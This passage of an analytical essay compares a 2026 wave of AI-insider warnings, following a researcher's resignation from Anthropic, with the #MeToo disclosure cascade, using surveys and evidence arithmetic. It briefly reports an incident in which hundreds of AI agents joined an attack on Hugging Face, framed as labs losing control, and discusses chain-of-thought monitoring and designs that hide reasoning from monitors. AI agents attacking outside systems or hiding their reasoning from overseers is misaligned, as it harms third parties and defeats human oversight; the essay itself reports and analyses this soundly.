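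The thread accused the two companies of slightly different things. In the Turkish translation printed in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon says that many people at OpenAI have not really taken in the danger, while people at Anthropic understand it but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to build the technology themselves.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), called Coxon correct the same evening and said Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also safety researchers at Anthropic, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

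Coxon appeared on CNN on Wednesday. On Thursday Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group meant to help workers hold their companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged staff to think about whether to leave and, if they stayed, how to use their leverage. On Friday Andreas Kirsch, then still at Google DeepMind, wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Zeteo's remark on his post suggests he expected it to get him into trouble. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that week that the companies needed to slow down.

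By the end of the week the press had named at least nine current employees who had followed Coxon. Five worked at Anthropic, three at OpenAI and one at DeepMind, and at least six of the nine worked on safety. CNN counted dozens of supporters in the industry, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

Much more happened in private, as about a dozen employees told the New York Times, whose report The Irish Times republished. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed Coxon's posts in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, and six of those interviewed said that staff were urging executives to pause development. Some joked that they could no longer keep track of all their open letters and safety group chats.

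The executives mostly agreed. Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry had to improve its models more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon endorsed it. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) quotes Amodei as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and objects that he then published a plan to keep building. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. They also feared that an agreement to slow down together might break competition law, and that Chinese companies would overtake them.

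On 15 September Coxon sharpened his criticism, writing that Anthropic had "largely initiated" the race towards self-improving AI and had justified this by believing that the race was inevitable.

### The interviews at frominside.ai

After Coxon's resignation, the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on frominside.ai. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda, who still works at DeepMind, put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the danger. His colleague Mary Phuong invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company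 pays her.

These twelve people are a poor guide to what AI staff generally think. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports Palisade's admission that it approached people through its contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety staff are over-represented. Palisade had published only twelve of the 22 interviews it filmed. Only one of the twelve had worked at Anthropic, and he had left. The interviews are better evidence that current DeepMind employees were now willing to give a number on camera under their own names.

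### Checking the view counts

Lichtenberg's comparison between Coxon and earlier speakers needs checking, because Fortune used generative AI in the research, though an editor verified the result. He reported that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* gives more than 115 million. paddo reported 169 million by 13 September, and Slashdot and Understanding AI both reported more than 170 million a few days later. The figures are consistent, and almost all the growth came in the first five days. However, they presumably all come from X's view counter, so they don't test its accuracy, and one person can see a post several times.

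The view counts for the earlier posts are less well supported. Paddo said Coxon's post had 28 times the views of Leike's, which implies about 6 million for Leike. That fits Lichtenberg's 6.1 million, but paddo may have taken the figure from Fortune. Sharma's 1 million appears only in Lichtenberg's article and covers only two days. Even if the true counts were twice as high, Coxon's post would still have had more than ten times as many views as Leike's and far more than Sharma's, so it is safe to conclude that it reached a much larger audience.

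### Old fears and new ones

If thresholds explain the wave, the people who followed Coxon should have been worried before he spoke, whereas if the summer's events explain it, many of them should have become worried only recently. The next table sorts some of the speakers by when they became worried, as far as their statements show this.

| Speaker | When | What their words indicate |
|---|---|---|
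| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | 6 September | Already wanted slowing to be possible, since OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July letter |
| Aidan Clark, OpenAI | 8 September, before Coxon | A new doubt, which he was having "for the first time" |
| Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic | 8 September | A gradual worry that the summer's incidents made worse |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | 8 September, after Coxon | No date, but he had an estimate ready within hours |
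| Joe Benton, Anthropic | By 10 September | No date, but he recognised what Coxon described |
| Drake Thomas, Anthropic | By 11 September | No date, but he described a fear that many colleagues shared |
| Andreas Kirsch, Google DeepMind | 11 September | No date |

Clark is the only one who clearly described a new concern, and he was not following Coxon. He may have been following Pachocki, his own company's chief scientist, who had posted two days earlier. Nobody quoted in the press said that Coxon had changed their mind. A researcher who can estimate the risk of extinction in an evening has thought about it before, and the Anthropic employee who told colleagues "It's what we've all been saying" was referring to earlier conversations.

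Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, said he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and others were "actually just" scared and were not marketing anything. He seems to have been answering outsiders who doubted that the fear was real. This suggests that staff still had something to reveal after years of public talk about extinction, because they had not convinced people that they meant it literally.

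The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024, long before any model attacked Hugging Face. The median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power at 10%, and the mean was 18%. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts approached replied, 1,489 in all, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Still, the median is about what Hubinger and Nanda said in 2026, so the followers' estimates probably weren't a reaction to the summer's events.

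People can hold a view for a long time before they feel strongly about it. Coxon told an interviewer that his decision to leave was "mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped". Someone like that already had the opinion before he became willing to act on it, and a threshold model treats the opinion and the willingness as the same thing.

### A cascade among staff

Connor Leahy, who runs the American arm of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that people had long feared seeming "too alarmist, too extreme", but that there was now "a bit of a dam break". As a campaigner, he has an interest in describing it that way, but the order of events supports him. Hubinger, Marks and Benton all addressed what Coxon had written before Amodei published his agreement. They couldn't yet be sure how the company would react, though they knew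 that its chief executive had talked openly about the danger for years.

However, a cascade depends on people learning something from each new speaker, and AI staff had little to learn about one another's opinions. They had been comparing fears at parties and in group chats, and more than 1,100 had signed the July letter. They most likely learned from Hubinger that someone in his position could publicly say "more than 10%" and keep his job.

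Most of the followers responded directly to Coxon, as women had responded to Alyssa Milano's invitation in 2017, rather than to each other. It is therefore hard to tell whether Benton would have posted if Hubinger had not gone first. The few dozen public supporters were also far fewer than the July signatories. The cascade seems to have moved people, mainly safety researchers, from signing something mild to saying something blunt.

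Staff backing made Coxon harder to dismiss as a lone eccentric, and Lichtenberg counts it among the things that set his resignation apart. But it would not explain the size of the audience, because 170 million views cannot have come from the industry's own employees.

### The Hugging Face attack as a shared shock

Nine of the employees who spoke to the New York Times said that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind met after the July attack to discuss what to do, and that many agreed the companies were building AI too fast. The scale of the attack became clear only in late August, when the non-profits METR and Redwood Research published their investigation. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Coxon described the report as an alarming turning point, according to a Wall Street Journal account carried in Hindustan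 Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. He resigned less than two weeks after the report came out.

The attack may have alarmed people, as it alarmed Coxon. It also gave them common knowledge of the danger, much as shared bad news does in Cheng and Hsiaw's model of harassment. It made the warnings easier to defend, because after July a researcher who said that companies could lose control of their systems could point to a case when a company had, rather than only predict it.

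The timing supports this explanation more than any other, since the July letter, the meetings, the METR report, Pachocki's post, Clark's doubts and Coxon's resignation all came within about two months of the attack. But Leike, Saunders and Sharma had resigned and spoken without any such event, so the first people to speak don't need a shock, though one may be necessary for dozens of others to follow them.

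Staff gave CNN another reason for urgency, unrelated to the attack. They expect AI systems to do more of the work of building AI, and think that companies will then need them less and listen to them less. A researcher who believes this expects to lose influence by waiting for others to speak, so she has a reason to speak sooner even if doing so is no less dangerous. The models were improving fast that summer, and this belief might have simultaneously made everybody more willing to speak. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

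### A public already hostile to AI

In February and March 2026, polls found that American opinion of data centres shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres rapidly was not good, and 77% worried about electricity prices. In other polls, at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year. Hinton and Leike had no comparable public opposition to draw on, and Sharma resigned just as this opposition was beginning.

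Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks that years of attempts to raise public alarm about AI had little effect until the attack on Hugging Face and the mathematical results made people more receptive. He also partly credits ordinary publicity. Coxon had arranged an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal, and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's very popular podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked advocacy groups to spread his post, which he considers normal practice, but he doubts that anyone expected it to spread so far.

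Hostility to AI companies better explains why strangers were ready to hear bad news about them than why their employees spoke. That hostility already existed in July, when more than 1,100 staff signed a letter that attracted far less attention. The letter also followed a recent shock and had many colleagues acting together, so the three explanations combined don't fully account for the difference in attention. The form of the disclosures probably explains the rest. A young man giving up his job because his employer might kill everybody is a simpler story than a request for pacing tools, and the wording, the newspaper exclusive and some luck may also have helped.

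Of the three explanations, the shock best explains why so many insiders spoke that summer, and public hostility best explains the size of the audience. The cascade among staff explains only the burst of blunter statements between 8 and 12 September.

### Availability cascades

The warning may have spread among the public through a different kind of cascade. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein argued in 1999 that this habit can reinforce itself. When people repeat a fear, it comes to mind more easily, so more people find it plausible and repeat it in turn.

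Suppose a resident of a small town blames a new phone mast for her headaches. Most people get headaches, and several neighbours start to blame the mast for theirs. The local newspaper prints their stories, the council holds a meeting, and by spring half the town believes the mast is harmful, although nobody has measured anything. The belief would spread in the same way if the mast really were harmful.

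People join such a cascade for two reasons. Some take other people's concern as evidence, which is reasonable until most of those people are also relying on the concern of others. Lichtenberg describes this as an information cascade, in which people set aside their own judgement because so many have already chosen. The hundredth endorsement adds almost no evidence, because it rests on the 99 before it. Others join because doubting the danger would make them look callous or foolish, so they keep their doubts to themselves.

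The second reason complicates the story of September 2026, since preference falsification can run in either direction. Before Coxon's post, a frightened researcher might have played down her fear in public. Afterwards, an Anthropic researcher who thought the talk of extinction overblown might have kept quiet while her colleagues announced how scared they were. Lambert, who considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, says his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic commonly describe a "religious energy" among people who work there. That is gossip from outsiders, but if it is even partly right, the number of people who agreed with Coxon is a poor guide to how many disagreed.

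This objection applies less to the safety researchers' own estimates, because many of them probably formed those estimates before the publicity. Their agreement is still weak evidence if they had all read the same arguments.

### What speaking cost Coxon

Coxon gave up less money than Kokotajlo had risked in 2024. Anthropic's staff must complete six months before any of their equity vests, and Coxon resigned after four, so he lost unvested stock but nothing he already owned. He told Axios that he no longer gained from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still holds equity in OpenAI, which he had just accused of gambling with everyone's lives, so he had a small financial reason not to write the post.

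He also had little to reveal, which made his warning hard to punish as a leak. He said he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead of its rivals, and that he was worried about where the industry was heading.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had campaigned inside the company to keep AI systems open to human inspection. The models OpenAI introduced in late 2024 work through problems in written steps, called a chain of thought, which researchers read for signs of misbehaviour. By the summer of 2026 staff at some AI companies were discussing designs that could reason for longer while writing down less.

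Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it to about two dozen colleagues, including Pachocki, and wrote a similar one with others. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed the company's secrets before sharing it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the records.

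On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI treated the report as a possible leak and looked for the source. Its security staff suspected Greenblatt of passing on inside information and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later managers called the three researchers into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies being the source, and all three say they never shared confidential information outside OpenAI.

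They say they were each given a different reason, none in writing. Korbak says managers objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says managers told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says they accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

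OpenAI answered on 9 October. Its research leaders wrote that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR there had been more than one violation and that not all of them concerned outside evaluators. A spokeswoman also said that Wang's access to the email account was not itself the problem, and that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI did not say what else the three had done, citing the privacy of employment matters.

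The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. In the researchers' favour, OpenAI gave them vague reasons, and three people who had pushed for the same cause lost their jobs at the same hour. In OpenAI's favour, somebody seems to have leaked, and it had a legitimate interest in finding out who. Hundreds of its employees, including Wang, had signed the July letter, and there is no report that it dismissed the other signatories, or that it dismissed Clark and Steele for what they said in September. Balesni allowed for an innocent explanation. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, part of him wished it had been only a badly run investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep.

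Both sides could be partly right. A company hunting for a leak will look first at employees who talk to outsiders, and at an AI company many of them are safety researchers who work with independent evaluators. An honest leak inquiry could therefore focus mostly on safety staff even if nobody intended to punish them for their views.

Their colleagues would have reason to be nervous in either case. In a letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak and the others said that if conduct that was normal in September could end a career in October, everybody would have to guess where the line was. They said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The three have a grievance, but their account fits Paluck's remark about watching what happens to those who step forward. Colleagues had seen Clark post publicly with no visible consequence, and three people dismissed after private contact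 with outsiders. They could reasonably conclude that posting opinions on X was safer than talking to an auditor.

OpenAI had already dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. AIWI's summary of the anonymous cases reports that the company later built a tool to identify which employees had access to leaked information.

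### From October to December 2026

Kirsch and Sofia Liguori publicly criticized Google in October, which shows that some insiders were still willing to speak after the dismissals at OpenAI. But they were at a different company and spoke mainly about military work.

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked him to promise not to fire staff for sharing safety information, and to say what the three had shared and why that justified dismissal. They set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

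The representatives also raised the warnings that two employees had given about weak oversight of testing, months before the attack on Hugging Face. Executives had dismissed those warnings to keep releases on schedule. On the day of the letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors, when run on records of the attack, would have flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. Monitors are easier to build for an attack that has already happened, but the result suggests that the two employees had a point.

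Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut its ties with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements that let METR and three other outside assessors (Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also reports that California had sued OpenAI, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control and that the company's culture put growth ahead of safety.

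The agreements limit what the assessors can pass on from staff. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. He reports that the dismissed researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Wang had worried that staff would be too afraid to tell the auditors what was going on. Under these terms, the accounts of employees who do speak might still go unpublished.

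At the start of December, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff should object more loudly and sometimes resign in public. He says such pressure has worked well for the modest effort behind it, partly because companies fear that their employees will decide they are "the bad guys" and leave. One of his examples is a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been quietly circulating and that someone leaked anonymously. Wiblin says the bill would make it extremely hard for the government to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

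## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Dozens of AI insiders have bluntly warned the public, while thousands of their colleagues have said nothing. The #MeToo argument explains both facts if its five premises hold for AI staff as well as harassment victims. Some of the premises fit the AI companies much better than others.

### Was the worry ever hidden?

Premise 1, that many people hold a concern they do not voice in public, fits this case poorly because plenty of people had already voiced theirs. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, lists Sam Altman, an OpenAI co-founder and an OpenAI board member among the signatories. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation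 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Altman has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Employees also spoke out. More than 1,250 signed the letter of July 2026, including Meta's chief AI scientist, according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*.

Researchers had also been reporting their fears in surveys, which AI Impacts has run since 2016. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. For the latest round, in December 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 1,580 usable replies. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 51% of those who answered the extinction question put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

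A response rate of 10% leaves room for bias. If researchers who put the chance at 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be about 26%, since 26 of them would send 78 replies for every 74 from the remaining 74. That would still be a large share of the field.

Question wording matters as much here as it did in the harassment surveys. The table includes a small poll by the news site Cybernews, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, and a separate study that Portfolio mentions.

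| Who answered | What the researchers asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI authors, 2023 | The chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power | median 5% |
| 1,489 AI authors, December 2024 | The same, in three wordings | median 10% |
| 103 AI authors, October 2026 | Whether self-improving AI could plausibly become a major risk to humanity within five years | 30% very plausible, 33% somewhat, 8% not at all |
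| More than 4,000 AI researchers | What worries them most, in their own words | 3% named existential risk |

Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something else day to day. In the 2024 round, 83% of respondents thought AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

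These surveys do not show what AI insiders think. AI Impacts believes insiders are under-represented in its sample because their companies publish less and less at the venues from which it took names. Self-selected groups can also give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% when the audience at a public event at Harvard answered nearly the same extinction question. AIWI has invited staff at six companies to take an anonymous survey and promised not to rank the companies, so respondents have no reason to flatter their employer. But even an anonymous survey shows only what people believe. To measure how much they conceal, a researcher would have to promise anonymity to only half of the staff, as Bursztyn and colleagues did in their study of donations.

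The best defence of premise 1 is that a figure can be public without being common knowledge. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes the online panic of September 2026 to millions of people having "discovered" that leading AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction, although they could have looked those odds up years earlier. The executives' remarks were a little like Seth MacFarlane's joke about Weinstein, because listeners could take them for something else, in this case salesmanship. In 2023 Altman urged the US Senate to license AI developers, but he later told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, so an OpenAI employee who still held his 2023 view now disagreed with the chief executive.

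*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a report commissioned by the US government, which claimed that workers at some of the leading AI companies also had significant concerns about the safety of their work. Premise 1 therefore holds only narrowly, mainly for how frightened staff were and what they thought of their employers. Weinstein's victims had kept much more than that to themselves.

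### Reasons for silence other than fear

Premise 2 is that people keep quiet because they expect to be penalized and are unsure what others think. Probably few harassment victims kept quiet because they approved of what the man did, but an AI researcher may say nothing because she thinks Jacob Coxon is wrong.

Many AI company insiders probably have no safety complaint to disclose. Axios has reported that most people at the AI companies remain confident that they can steer the technology without damaging society or causing big job losses. AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. In the Cybernews poll, nearly 40% wanted the most advanced work slowed down, but almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. A person can also accept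 the danger and have no complaint. One OpenAI employee wrote in 2025 that dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, that the odds of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades were tiny, and that speeding up OpenAI's work felt good.

AI staff can also act together quickly when they want to. Platformer recalls that when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned, and he was back in five days. They shared a financial motive, since their equity stood to be worth millions under him, and some may have joined in only because their colleagues had. Even so, the episode strongly suggests that staff at an AI company can find out what their colleagues want.

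Others who are worried keep quiet because they think they achieve more that way. The OpenAI employee was writing in an online debate about whether safety researchers who want the whole race to stop should say so publicly. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind argued that they mostly should not. In the researcher's view, a ban had little political chance, and it would be surprising if even 50 of the companies' thousands of employees publicly supported one, so the public would see only a disagreement among experts. The researcher also argued that companies let staff give interviews as long as they trust them not to produce embarrassing headlines, and that anyone who breaks that trust loses permission. Worst of all, senior managers might come to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers and stop listening to them. The researcher thought a persuasive memo to colleagues would do more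 good.

Opponents replied that politicians look to the companies' own researchers for a signal, and that a cheerful interview about technical work gives the impression that somebody has the problem under control. They argued that twelve respected people at one company, rather than thousands, might be enough to make it possible to discuss stopping there. If a company would punish a researcher for a passing remark that the race is reckless, they said, the researcher has a good reason to work somewhere else.

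The estimate of 50 has been fairly accurate. The press counted dozens of people in the industry who supported Coxon, and most of them endorsed his warning without asking for a ban.

Someone who keeps quiet to protect her influence expects speaking up to hurt her cause rather than her salary, so she needs a different remedy. A whistleblower law can get a researcher her job back, but it can't make an executive take her seriously again. Knowing that many colleagues agree with her might help more, since managers can't dismiss half the staff as troublemakers.

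Coxon described another motive with no real counterpart in the harassment cases. In Stanciuc's summary of his argument, researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. It seems unlikely that any actress protected Weinstein for fear that a worse producer would replace him.

The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* describes a survey of staff at the leading AI companies in which roughly half of those who answered doubted their ability to judge whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. These insiders resemble the women who had not yet decided that what happened to them was harassment, since both groups are unsure rather than hiding a grievance.

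Fear does play a part. In the same 2025 debate, a former OpenAI employee described a vague dread of talking publicly while working there, even when they were almost indifferent about leaving. Looking back, they often couldn't name anything concrete to fear. This kind of vague fear probably does more to keep well-paid people quiet than any specific threat.

Departures could in principle separate these motives, because someone who leaves no longer needs influence inside the company or fears dismissal, while someone who thought the company was doing fine will still think so. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, said in September that Coxon was right, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight, SMARTmania reports. But critics who leave get into the news,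 and nobody seems to have counted those who leave without criticising.

### Who can afford to speak

Premise 3, that people differ in how many others must speak before they will, is surely true of AI staff. But AI staff also differ in their circumstances, and their circumstances alone may explain who speaks.

Four researchers who all think the same AI company is reckless could face different risks if they spoke out. One has left the company and sold her shares, so she risks little. Another has $3 million in equity that she expects to sell in six months. If she thinks speaking now carries a 10% chance of losing it, her expected loss is $300,000, which drops to nothing once she has sold. A third is in the United States on an H-1B visa. If she loses her job, she generally has 60 days to find another sponsor or some other legal basis for staying. The fourth leads a team and is so hard to replace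 that the company would hesitate to dismiss her for anything.

Most of the early speakers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike, William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo, Mrinank Sharma and Coxon, had left or were leaving when they spoke. They could speak once they had a way out, whether or not anyone had spoken before them. Harassment victims also differed in how freely they could speak, and Ashley Judd could risk naming Weinstein in 2017 when an assistant could not. But an AI employee's ability to speak, unlike an actress's, might depend on the date of a company event such as a share sale. If twenty people spoke in the month after a share sale, it would look like a disclosure cascade, even if none of them had noticed the others. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to sell shares to the public, so this may happen.

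Thresholds still help to explain what happened in September 2026. At least nine of the people who followed Coxon were current employees. Their visas and shares had not changed that week, but somebody else had now spoken.

When insiders resign before speaking out, their colleagues learn that it is safe to speak after leaving, but little about what happens to someone who speaks while still employed. Evan Hubinger's post was more informative in this respect because he kept his job. Each resignation also removes one of the boldest people from the company. If everyone with a threshold near zero leaves, the remaining employees may all be waiting for someone else to speak first.

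### When two warnings count as one

Premise 4 is that each person who speaks publicly makes the next one safer or more credible. Among AI staff, earlier speakers do make later ones safer, but mostly not more credible. This difference in credibility is the largest between the two cases.

Suppose a report is five times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. The report then favours the claim 5 to 1. If two people make such reports independently, the ratios multiply, and together the reports favour the claim 25 to 1. If the second person is only repeating the first, her report adds no evidence and the ratio stays at 5 to 1.

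A second report may be only partly independent of the first. Suppose a second person relying on her own knowledge would make the report half of the time if the claim were true and a tenth of the time if it were false, but there is an even chance that she will just repeat the first person. She will then make the report 75% of the time if the claim is true and 55% of the time if it is false. Her report favours the claim by only about 1.4 to 1. If the first report favours it by 5 to 1, the two together favour it by about 7 to 1.

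The table shows how this affects a listener who starts with odds of 10 to 1 against the claim, a probability of 9%.

| What the listener hears | Combined strength | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 5 to 1 | 33% |
| Two independent reports | 25 to 1 | 71% |
| Two reports, the second with an even chance of being an echo | about 7 to 1 | 41% |
| Two reports, the second certainly an echo | 5 to 1 | 33% |

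Accusations of harassment are often nearly independent of one another. Each woman describes something that happened to her when the other accusers were not present. A later accuser may have read the earlier accounts, but a woman who told a friend ten years before the scandal cannot have been copying them.

Warnings of extinction are closer to the last row. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Coxon's claim that people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within the next ten years. Both are forecasts. Hubinger also said that the risk from present models was low, so his estimate concerns systems that nobody has built, and no colleague can confirm having seen what they do. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports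 that Hinton told the BBC in the same week that he did not find odds of 10% over ten years unreasonable. He added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Hubinger and Hinton are two well-informed people who find the same arguments plausible, and they should not be counted as two witnesses to a 10% risk.

AI staff read the same papers, work on similar systems and talk to one another. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed many of them at once, but it is one piece of evidence however many people cite it. A thousand signatures on a letter may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than a dozen.

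This objection has limits, because Coxon made a claim about the present as well as the future when he said that his colleagues were privately afraid. Each colleague has first-hand knowledge of their own fear. When Hubinger, Joe Benton and Drake Thomas said that the fear was real, they corroborated Coxon much as one of Weinstein's accusers corroborated another. Their posts are good evidence that safety researchers at Anthropic are frightened, but rather weak evidence that their fear is justified.

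Numbers can protect critics even when they didn't form their views independently. A company that would dismiss one critic may hesitate to dismiss forty, even if all forty got their opinions from the same essay. A cascade of disclosures at an AI company can therefore spread as fast as one about harassment while providing far less evidence about whether the speakers are right.

The comparison works much better for reports of things that insiders have seen. Besides the shortened safety tests, the anonymous sources in AIWI's summary said that xAI's safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025, and that OpenAI had suppressed internal research on AI's harm to the economy. Sources in other cases said that xAI made no reports of child abuse material in 2024 to the American clearing house that collects them, and that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model for public benchmarks.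 These are claims about past events that records or a second witness could settle. If two engineers on different teams each saw a test cut short, their accounts can support each other at something like 25 to 1.

AIWI took the sixteen anonymous cases from public reporting and did not ask the companies for their side. Two newspaper stories may also rest on the same employee, in which case the reader is back to 5 to 1 without knowing it. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the New York Times in June 2024 was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. His account was secondhand, so one person who had handled the release would have been better evidence than any number who had only heard about it.

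Some claims hardly need a second witness because other people can check them. Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee, complained in 2024 that the company's image generator produced violent and harmful pictures, and anyone with access to the product could test this. Microsoft changed the product, and Jones still worked there when AIWI last updated its list in March 2026.

AIWI notes that anonymous disclosures tend to be more specific about operations than named ones. This fits poorly with premise 4. AI staff tend to put their names to forecasts, which gain little from many people making them, and to stay anonymous when they describe events, where having many accounts would help a lot. In the accusations that made #MeToo famous, women described events under their own names.

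### What a gag agreement costs the public

Premise 5 is that gag agreements hold the process back. The same arithmetic shows which agreements do the most damage. If a hundred people have already said that AI could cause human extinction, and they all rely on the same arguments, the public loses almost nothing if another is silenced. If only two people know that a company skipped a test, silencing one of them cuts the evidence from 25 to 1 to 5 to 1, and silencing both removes it. So an NDA that hides a fact usually does more harm than a non-disparagement clause that stops someone from repeating an opinion already in the newspapers.

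OpenAI released its former staff from non-disparagement terms in May 2024, and the letter that followed in June contained few revelations. Platformer's reporter complained of people who "fail to connect high-level hand-wringing about their companies" to particular products and decisions. The lack of revelations is evidence against premise 5, because if those terms had been suppressing many secrets, some should have come out once they were lifted.

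But OpenAI had lifted only the ban on criticism. The duty of confidentiality stayed, and researchers who are free to criticise but not to disclose will raise general alarm with hardly any detail, as the letter's signatories did. The letter may also have lacked detail because the signatories knew of nothing worse. Coxon said in 2026 that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. Public statements alone cannot show which explanation is right, because detailed allegations would be rare both at a company with an effective NDA and at one with nothing to disclose.

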